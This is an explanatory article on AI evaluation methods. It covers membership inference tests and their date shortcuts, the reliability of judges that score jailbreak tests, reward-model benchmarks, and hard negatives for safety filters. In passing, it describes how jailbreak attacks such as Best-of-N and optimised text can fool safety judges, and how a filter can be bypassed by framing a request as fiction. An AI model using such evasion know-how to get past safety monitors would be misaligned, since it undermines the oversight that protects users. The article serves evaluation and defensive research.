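*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The positives are *members*, texts that were in the data, and the negatives are *non-members*, texts that were not. Researchers call the methods "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to privacy. For example, someone who can tell that a hospital's model was trained on a person's record learns that the person was a patient there. Publishers would like to use the same methods to show that a developer copied their work, and evaluators would like to use them to check whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data.

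Most attacks start from the model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token of a text. Loss tends to be lower on text the model has trained on, but it is also low on simple or familiar text, so many attacks try to correct for difficulty. Zlib, one of the oldest, divides the loss by the text's size after file compression. Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, because text from outside the training data should contain more very unlikely tokens.

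To test a membership inference attack on a small model, a researcher can split a dataset at random, train the model on one half and check whether the attack can tell the halves apart. Large language models cost too much to train just for such a test, and their developers often keep the training data secret. Evaluators therefore take a released model and look for texts that weren't in its training data, called non-members. The easiest way to be sure that a text is a non-member is to choose one written after the model was trained.

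### A rule that reads only the years

Suppose a test has 100 passages about events before 2017, all members, and 100 about events in 2023 or later, all non-members. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Years mentioned in the passage | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Only years before 2023 | 70 | 5 |
| None | 30 | 15 |
| 2023 or later | 0 | 80 |

A rule that labels every passage in the first row "member" catches 70% of members with a 5% false positive rate. If it also ranks passages without a year above those that mention 2023 or later, its AUROC is 0.945. The rule doesn't use the model, so it would score the same if the developer had trained the model on none of these passages.

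An attack that does query the model can pick up the date indirectly. A model trained in 2020 will predict a passage about a 2023 referendum badly, because the events happened after its training. It would probably do better on a passage about a 2014 hurricane, even if the developer left that passage out of the training data. If all the members are old and all the non-members are new, the test can't distinguish membership from familiarity with a period.

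### What the first results seemed to show

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob and a test set of this kind, WikiMIA, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. WikiMIA has 394 Wikipedia pages about events from each period. They chose later events because no earlier model could have trained on them, which made the labels reliable. On this test, Min-K% Prob averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method.

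Shi and colleagues then looked for copyrighted books in the training data of GPT-3. They set the threshold by comparing 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised with 50 first published in 2023. For nearly 90 of 100 other copyrighted books, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts. The team saw this as strong evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on such books. OpenAI may well have done so, but a threshold that separates older books from new ones could flag an older book whether or not it was in the training data.

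Early in 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues raised doubts about these tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by changing only the non-members. The best attack on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had an AUROC of 0.58 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles that the developers had held back from the same collection, and 0.80 when they were articles from August 2023 onwards.

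### Eight test sets and their blind baselines

Das and colleagues showed how widespread the problem was by comparing the best published attack on each of eight test sets with a blind baseline that used only the text. Some baselines searched for dates. Others were classifiers that learned from part of the test set which words were more common among members, or lists of rare words and character sequences that occurred mostly in members.

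Several of the comparisons use recall at a low false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommended this measure because an attack that confidently identifies even a few members is a privacy risk.

| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017, after 2023 (WikiMIA) | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
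| Memorised books, books from 2023 on (BookMIA) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Older and newer Wikipedia articles | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Older and newer excerpts from research papers | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| All earlier research papers, papers from one later month | Recall at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from two successive months | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
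| Image captions in English, captions translated into English | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Old books added to Project Gutenberg before and after 2019 | Recall at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, the date rule alone had a recall of 52.3%. On three other test sets the margins are very small, and Duan's team had built two of these sets to show the effect of dates. The word classifiers also learned from labelled examples, which many published attacks do not use. Das and colleagues describe the attacks as "worse than chance", but an attack that performs worse than a blind baseline may still detect some membership.

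Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached a similar conclusion. Their word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and its most useful words were years. They found that researchers had used data of this kind to test at least ten new attacks, as well as privacy protections and methods for removing knowledge from models. Researchers have kept using such data despite the criticism. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports results on WikiMIA and a newer version, while noting that the newer one probably has the same problem with dates, and also adds a harder version.

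### Repairs that left other clues

Some of the eight test sets were designed to remove such differences. The Gutenberg set, for example, includes only books originally published between 1850 and 1910, in both groups. But the website had changed the standard text at the front of its books, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html". Even after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, word counts still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89, partly because the more recently added books contained fewer racial slurs.

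The dataset's creators had translated the non-member captions into English and chosen a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. But a few members still contained Russian letters or unusual spaces that the translation program hardly ever produced, which was a clue to their membership. Even a one-month difference in date can matter, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for submissions to a computer-vision conference with a March deadline.

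Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can also make a test easier. Suppose a rare page exists in two copies. A program that removes duplicates deletes one copy if both are in the training data, but keeps both if they are in the held-back data and it compares that data only with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *CheckMIABench* to argue that developers should remove duplicates from the whole collection before they split it. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with little overlap, the best attack's AUROC on computer code rose from 0.69 to 0.91, and Meeus's team later got 0.86 on that filtered code using word counts alone.

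### Results on random splits

Random assignment balances both known and unknown differences between the groups on average. If chance alone decides which texts go into training, only the model can contain information about which were chosen. This is why Das and colleagues recommend a clear split between training and held-out texts. On random splits of the Pile, a public text collection with a held-back part, the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Five recent attacks that had supposedly improved on older ones did no better than chance on an only moderately filtered version of the Pile.

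Wang's team found a way to get random non-members without a held-back set. Developers shuffle the training data and often save copies of the model during training. For a copy saved before the end of the first pass through the data, the texts already used are members and the texts still to come are non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the blind baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51, as they should, and so did six published attacks. The method requires the saved copies and the exact order of the data, which few developers publish.

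Some results are further above chance. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They selected members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality, rather than relying on a random split. Blind word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text. The two best attacks, one of which was Zlib, each had an average AUROC of 0.68.

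The scores behind this average varied widely by kind of text. Among the more effective attacks, the mean score was 0.86 on curated mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the Zlib attack scored 0.99 against the largest model. Checks for leaked test questions may therefore work better than checks for ordinary web pages. The scores could still be somewhat too high, because the team removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, and matching word frequencies does not necessarily correct for that.

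Shi, Xiang and colleagues also drew the members at random from the training data instead of matching them, which brought back differences between members and non-members. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of an attack based on plain loss rose by 0.29, while that of the Zlib attack fell by 0.31. A badly matched test can therefore understate a method's ability as well as overstate it.

### Stronger attacks and larger samples

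The low-compute attacks might fail because they are weak. Carlini's team had introduced a much stronger attack, LiRA, in which the attacker trains many *reference models*, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss on that text resembles more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test LiRA on random splits of web text.

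With 128 reference models per attack, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size. Repetition made members easier to detect. For one small model, the AUROC was 0.62 after one pass through its data and 0.74 after two passes through half as much. In another experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were not members. An outsider can't train 128 copies of a leading commercial model, and even if they could, many of the texts they most confidently identified as training data would not be.

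Membership tests become even less reliable if members are rare among the texts being tested. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that precision fell well below its earlier near-perfect level when the share of members was realistic and the models had standard protection against overfitting. The scores were still useful for ranking texts.

An easier option is to test many texts together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that current attacks on language models work only this way. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an attack with an AUROC of 0.55 on single passages would reach about 0.90 on averages over 100 independent passages. But averaging also magnifies shortcuts. A blind rule that reaches only 0.52 on single passages because of a difference in dates would reach 0.69 on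 groups of 100, so a blind baseline has to use groups of the same size as the attack.

### Evidence that could stand up in court

A publisher who uses a membership test to accuse a developer needs to know the test's false positive rate, which is how often it would flag a model that wasn't trained on the publisher's text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can calculate this rate for a commercial model, because doing so would require versions of the model trained without that text. Using unpublished drafts as non-members doesn't solve the problem, because other websites may quote or discuss the published version, and a model can become familiar with it from those sites without training on the original.

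The team's alternative is to add random text to a document before publishing it. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article, then later measure the model's loss on that number and on 999,999 random alternatives, and rank them all by loss. If the model's training was independent of the published number, that number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it has one of the ten lowest losses is 10 in 1,000,000, whatever else the model was trained on. This doesn't help with articles that are already online. For those, the team accept getting the model to reproduce a long stretch of the text as evidence.

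### An audit that reports its blind baseline

By late 2026, some audits included the check from the start. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a developer used a whole table in training. The models it studies learn from many tables how to predict a column in a new one. In one of its many measurements, the auditor gives the model rows with wrong answers and then asks about the same rows. A model that has trained on the table may still answer correctly.

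For the blind baseline, the team ran the same audit on another model that trained on none of the tables. An internal auditor, such as the developer, can train a classifier on tables known to be members or non-members, while an external data owner has only non-members for comparison. The results table gives AUROCs, using one choice of classifier for the internal audit.

| Model | Internal audit | Internal, blind | External audit | External, blind |
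|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| TabDPT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Without the blind column, TabDPT's 0.70 would look like a clear leak, but a model not trained on the tables had more than half of the same advantage over guessing. The result for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is much stronger, although a different blind model might have detected more of the differences between the tables. Wahdany and colleagues treat the gap between a model's score and the blind score as the real signal. In the external audit of SAP-RPT-1-OSS, that gap is 0.21, but part of it exists only because the blind score was below chance. A data owner using the audit would still see a non-member rank above a member about a third of the time.

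## Can the judges that score safety tests handle difficult answers?

An auditor of tabular models can check a verdict against the list of tables used in training, but a jailbreak test has no equivalent list. Evaluators usually use another model, called a *judge*, to classify each of the test's thousands of written answers as harmful or not. Judges tend to agree closely with people on ordinary validation sets, but several common ones do little better than chance on answers that another judge has already flagged. Their mistakes can make a model seem either more or less robust than it is.

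### Disagreement between judges

A judge is itself a detector, with harmful answers as its positives and harmless ones as its negatives. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is an easy negative. An answer that starts cooperatively and repeats the vocabulary of the request but gives nothing useful is a much harder one. Attacks can also produce garbled, encoded or fictional answers unlike anything in the judge's validation set.

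Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on 5.27 million answers from jailbreak tests. The attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. At least one judge must have been wrong in these cases, but the comparison can't show which. The team recommends that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand.

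### Answers that one judge had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared four judges with human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both plainly and with four attacks. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The judges then classified a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives two conflicting figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Changing the judges' threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks.

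The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, and answers to attacks were not consistently harder to judge than answers to plain requests. Llama's answers to plain requests were among the hardest in the study. HarmBench's own judge judged only 45% of them correctly, compared with 58% of Gemma 27B's answers to plain requests.

How the team selected answers probably explains much of this. They labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attacks fail and people would otherwise have spent their time labelling obvious refusals. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless answer in the study. The near-chance accuracy applies to these flagged answers, and the same judges would probably do much better on all the answers a jailbreak test produces. But the flagged answers are a reasonable sample for checking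 reported successes, since only flagged answers count as successes.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, whereas a judge may count a response as harmful only if it contains useful information.

The researchers built two new test sets from these results. One, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Part of that rise comes from choosing the requests after seeing the results. Success rates measured on ReliableBench should be more trustworthy, but it leaves out the harms that are hardest for judges to recognise.

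JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. These four can't average more than 25% on it, so their scores are a poor basis for comparing them with a new judge. To check whether the answers are hard for judges in general, the team tested each judge on answers that the other three all got wrong. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right about only 17% to 30% of these. Since the judges share so many mistakes, a majority vote among them does little to prevent errors. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

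### Correcting the attack success rate

A simple correction is to multiply the measured attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Suppose a judge flags the answers to 80% of requests under attack A, and 25% of those answers are harmful. Under attack B, it flags 50%, and 80% of those are harmful. The corrected rates are 20% for A and 40% for B, so B is the stronger attack.

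*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a reversal like this for Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would report about ten successes in 10,000 harmless answers.

The team suggests collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 25% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 94%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify similar ones.

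It is also unclear how large the correction should be. The paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent on whether 1,437 of the labelled answers were harmful or harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled answers was either 22% or 78%. The paper reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits 22% better.

Multiplying by precision can only lower the success rate, because it leaves out harmful answers the judge missed. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers in this study, so it can't show how many harmful ones the judge missed. Missed answers make a model look more robust than it is, and attackers can cause them on purpose. In earlier work that the paper summarises, specially optimised text made judges label every harmful output as safe.

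A full correction needs both kinds of error:

measured rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This works only if the recall and the false positive rate come from answers like those in the test.

### Relative grades at MLCommons

The judge in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, did not handle difficult answers reliably. Maple and colleagues report that this judge, a combination of several models, passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It had the best balance of the candidates they tried, and they had tuned it to miss few hazardous answers, accepting more false alarms.

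With those error rates, the benchmark would have measured an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even for models that never gave a harmful answer. Its overall unsafe rates, with and without jailbreaks, were both below 19%, so the false positive rate on the benchmark's own answers must have been much lower, perhaps because more of them were clear refusals.

The error rates come from 859 answers to just 15 underlying requests. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but a single person labelled the rest. The team also used these answers to choose the judge, which tends to make its error rates look lower than they would be on new answers.

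Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise but defend the benchmark's grades, which depend mainly on the ratio of a system's unsafe rate to that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor", and a ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 earns "Fair". They argue that the same judge scores both systems, so comparing them cancels part of its error.

| | Reference system | Other system | Ratio | Grade |
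|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 5% | 20% | 4.0 | Poor |
| Judge misses 16.4% of harmful answers | 4.2% | 16.7% | 4.0 | Poor |
| Judge also flags 10% of safe answers | 13.7% | 24.7% | 1.8 | Fair |

False alarms improve the worse system's grade here because, unlike missed unsafe answers, they don't cancel out of the ratio of the two systems' unsafe rates. The order of the two systems doesn't change as long as the judge makes the same errors on both. But the top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, so a perfectly safe system would fail to get it if the judge flagged more than one in a thousand of its answers.

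The measured rise under attack, 7.57 points, could be too low or too high. If the judge had a recall of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 10% both with and without jailbreaks, the true rise would be about 10 points. But if its false positive rate was 5% on answers to ordinary prompts and 13% on answers to jailbreaks, nearly the whole rise could come from the judge's errors. Maple's team acknowledge that errors may vary between attacks and systems and so may not cancel out. This is partly why they withheld each system's results for individual hazards.

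### Wrong answers that look as good as right ones

Other judges compare answers instead of classifying them. A *reward model* gives each answer a score, and developers use these scores to train language models or to choose the best of several answers. Evaluators test a reward model by giving it a good answer and one or more distractors and checking whether the good answer scores highest.

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind, with pairs of answers covering chat, reasoning and safety. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticise the common practice of taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then succeed by recognising the strong model's style.

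Liu's team had GPT-4o write both answers for most of their own pairs. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

The team wrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison is "easy" when the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table shows accuracy for four of the models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

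| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1%, but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR did best on the hard comparisons and worst on the easy ones, apparently because it prefers plainer answers. The hard comparisons are therefore hard only for models that favour length and formatting.

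A better hard score need not mean better judgment either. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a public preference dataset, and it scored 87.6% on the easy level, 70.6% on normal and 42.4% on hard. They then reweighted the training pairs to raise the hard score and lower the easy one. The hard score rose to 56.6%, the easy score fell to 73.6%, and the normal score fell slightly to 69.1%. The new model relied less on style but was no better at finding errors when the styles matched.

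### Pairs from a single model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, also took both answers in each pair from one model. They gave GPT-4o difficult questions with checkable answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

With a detailed prompt, GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 80.9%. The best reward model scored 64.3%, although reward models had scored up to 97% on similar mathematics and coding pairs in RewardBench. Tan's team think leaked training data probably inflated the older scores, so the new, harder distractors probably explain only part of the gap.

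GPT-4o's score is also better than it looks. Language-model judges compared each pair of answers in both orders and generally got no credit if their two verdicts conflicted, so guessing at random would score about 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't change its verdict and guessing would score 50%.

The pairs are especially hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64.3% of the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% of those made from its own. Judging ability also tracked problem-solving ability. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, close to its score as a judge. A judge is therefore likely to make many errors when grading work it couldn't do itself.

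### Three distractors and current scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new questions from real users and pairs each right answer with three wrong ones. Some wrong answers contain subtle factual errors, and others break a precise instruction, such as to avoid the letter "u". Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the number of wrong answers alone. A model that ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

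*Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists more recent scores on all three tests. Its own method uses a language model to apply evaluation criteria suited to each question.

| Test | Best score in the test's own paper | Best score listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, average of three levels | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 85.0% |

The improvement on RM-Bench is large. Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 92.8%, so its hard score must be at least 78%, even if its other two scores are perfect. The model has only 8 billion parameters, so the earlier failures were not inherent to small reward models.

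A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with how well a reward model chose the best of 16 answers (0.87 across 113 models), but they predicted training results less well. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar training results, as long as they suited the model being trained.

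The distractors in safety tests are still fairly easy. Skywork's first model scored 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety questions but 54.5% on code, and its successor scored 96.7% on safety in RewardBench 2. In both tests, most safety comparisons pair a refusal with an answer that complies. A reward model can get these right by recognising refusals and the kinds of request that call for them. It may still choose wrongly between two cautious-sounding answers when only one contains usable instructions for causing harm.

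## When is an easy negative the right one, and when is a hard one misleading?

Harder negatives would improve many safety tests, but not all. Most requests to a real product are ordinary, so easy negatives give the best estimate of how often a filter will wrongly flag users' requests. Hard negatives give better evidence that a detector responds to the property it is meant to detect. However, their labels are wrong more often, and how evaluators find or write them can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

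### Most false alarms come from ordinary requests

Suppose a product receives a million harmless requests and 1% of them are hard negatives, meaning they resemble attacks. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of hard negatives. At those rates, the probe would wrongly flag 6,930 ordinary requests and 671 hard negatives. Halving the error rate on ordinary requests would prevent about five times as many false alarms as eliminating every error on hard negatives. Hard negatives would cause most of the false alarms only if they made up more than about 9% of harmless traffic.

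Ordinary negatives can also reveal failures that hard ones miss. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues rejected flagged 6.04% of the hard-negative prompts and 9.84% of the harmless security conversations, slightly fewer than the selected probe in both cases. But it also flagged 82% of ordinary coding requests padded with harmless code. A team that tested only on hard negatives might have chosen this probe, which would have been useless to programmers with large projects.

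Easy negatives also take little effort to collect, and their labels are rarely in doubt, so evaluators can use many of them. With 33,132 ordinary prompts, the margin of error on the probe's 0.7% is about 0.1 percentage points. The hard-negative set apparently had only 149 prompts, so the true rate behind the 6.71% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

### How error weights change a ranking

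An operator choosing between detectors has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Google's team used a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They wanted a filter that would almost never flag ordinary prompts, and would accept occasional false positives on hard negatives.

If every false alarm does equal damage, weights of 50 and 2 suit a product in which about 4% of harmless requests resemble attacks (2 out of 52). A product with a different mix of users needs different weights, and these can change which detector is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of plain attacks, so on short, undisguised prompts they differ only in false alarms. The table adds up their weighted false positive rates, in percentage points, with the weight on ordinary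 prompts fixed at 50.

| Weight on hard negatives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 × 0.3 + 2 × 14.09 = 43.2 | 50 × 0.7 + 2 × 6.71 = 48.4 |
| 5 | 50 × 0.3 + 5 × 14.09 = 85.5 | 50 × 0.7 + 5 × 6.71 = 68.6 |

Flash has the lower total at Google's weight of 2, and the probe has the lower total at 5. The order changes at a weight of about 3, which corresponds to a product where roughly 6% of harmless requests resemble attacks. The calculation excludes the cost of running the detectors, which is far lower for the probe.

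The ranking also depends on the weight given to misses. Kramár's team originally set it to 1, then raised it to 5 because they found the resulting miss rates too high. With a weight of 1, Flash came eighth in their full comparison instead of first, and the selected type of probe came second instead of sixth. Flash gives a fixed verdict, whereas the team could choose a new threshold for the probe to suit the weight. With the threshold chosen for a weight of 1, the probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts, but it missed 17% of plain attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of attacks disguised as stories instead of 42%.

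### Wrong labels collect among hard cases

Suppose 10% of the "hard negatives" in a test are really positives. A perfect detector will flag exactly those, and the evaluator will record a false positive rate of 10%. A detector that flags nothing will appear to have a perfect score on the same set. If *m* is the share of negatives with the wrong label, then:

measured false positive rate = (1 − *m*) × true false positive rate + *m* × recall on the mislabelled positives

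With *m* at 10%, a detector with a true false positive rate of 3% and a recall of 90% would have a measured false positive rate of 11.7%. A detector with a true false positive rate of 6% and a recall of 30% would have a measured rate of 8.4%, so it would look better despite being worse in both respects.

Searching for hard negatives makes the problem of wrong labels worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts are really harmful, and an evaluator keeps the 500 that a good detector finds most suspicious. If those include 90 of the harmful ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 18%. *ARHN* (2026) lists several remedies used in training search engines. One is to discard negatives that seem too hard, but in a safety test this would also remove some genuine hard negatives.

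Safety data provide direct evidence of this. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection for training safety filters. The annotators changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which often disguise their intent, and for 7.0% of the others. The paper describes these as shares of the prompts originally labelled safe, but its overall figures add up only as shares of all prompts. If they are shares of all prompts, the rates among those originally labelled safe are higher. The annotators could also be wrong. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person judged 161 of 1,050 model responses harmful and another judged 103 harmful.

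Humanity's Last Exam shows how severe the problem can become. It contains 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the exam in *HLE-Verified*, accepting 668 questions as written, revising 1,143 and remaining uncertain about 689. Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions with faulty wording or answers once these were corrected.

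Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 98 of the exam's questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. The question or its official answer was faulty in 86 cases, the grading program had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model had made a mistake in only 8. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a much lower rate, 16 wrong official answers among 99 physics questions from the exam. Ansari's team also counted ambiguous questions as faulty and looked only at apparent failures, which are more likely to involve faulty questions. In a test for dangerous knowledge, errors like these would make a model look safer than it is.

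Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their cyberattack detectors' poor results, too. The selected probe flagged about ten hard-negative prompts, so five wrong labels could account for half of its apparent false alarms.

### Cases chosen because one model fails on them

A test built from one model's mistakes can be unfair even if its labels are correct. Suppose two detectors each get 900 of the same 1,000 cases right and share 20 of their 100 errors. On a test made from the first detector's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A test made from the second detector's errors reverses the scores, although the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000 cases.

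Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting cases a model fails on is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a test rewards new models for making different errors rather than fewer, because it lacks the cases that would expose the new errors. It can also leave out whole skills the original model already had. If a filter handles recipes well, a test built from its failures won't contain any recipes, so a new filter could block every recipe without lowering its score.

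Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of adversarial filtering on the scores of 18 language models. They trained many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. On a task with three possible answers, judging whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

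The models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering. A model tested on a set it had filtered usually fell several places and never rose. Stronger filtering models also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison came to depend on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how hard the set is.

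Models fail on different safety prompts too. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of them, but all seven did so for only 18. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no model from another family did. A benchmark built from Gemma's failures would therefore make other families look safer than they are.

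### Generated prompts and unrealistic ones

Developers can generate hard negatives in bulk, but doing so may leave shortcuts in the data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of harmless training prompts that sound dangerous. Its 18 types include words with both a dangerous and an innocent meaning, historical discussion and harmful themes in explicit fiction. Seven of the types combine an alarming term with a safe context. This variety is useful for training, but a detector could learn to treat the safe context as a sign that a prompt is harmless. If such contexts appeared in 60% of a test's negatives and none of its attacks, a detector that flagged every prompt without one could reach a balanced accuracy of 80%, yet an attacker could get past it by claiming to be writing a novel.

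The filtering would also bias the results if somebody used FakeHarm as a test. The researchers removed prompts that the WildGuard classifier judged harmful and prompts that the model they were training did not answer properly. On the remaining prompts, WildGuard would appear to make no false alarms and the model would appear to refuse almost nothing, while a new detector would have no such advantage.

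Some hard cases are so contrived that they may never occur in use. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see various system prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of prompts from the honesty test MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that asking the question may have made the models suspicious. But if a model treats a scenario as fiction, its responses are weak evidence about how a deception detector will perform in a real product.

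An unrealistic test can also lead to a bad threshold. If a developer raises the threshold until the filter stops flagging questions about stabbing balloons, the filter will miss more attacks in exchange for fewer errors on a question that hardly anyone asks. The balloon question is still a fair test of whether the filter reacts to harm or to the word "stab".

### Which negatives each claim needs

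Whether any of these faults matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Cases that can support it |
|---|---|
| The filter will rarely get in users' way | Realistic negatives, in the proportions found in the product's own traffic |
| The detector responds to the property itself | Hard negatives with carefully checked labels, whether or not they are common |
| An opponent can't get past the detector | Attacks adapted to that detector, at a threshold that users can tolerate |

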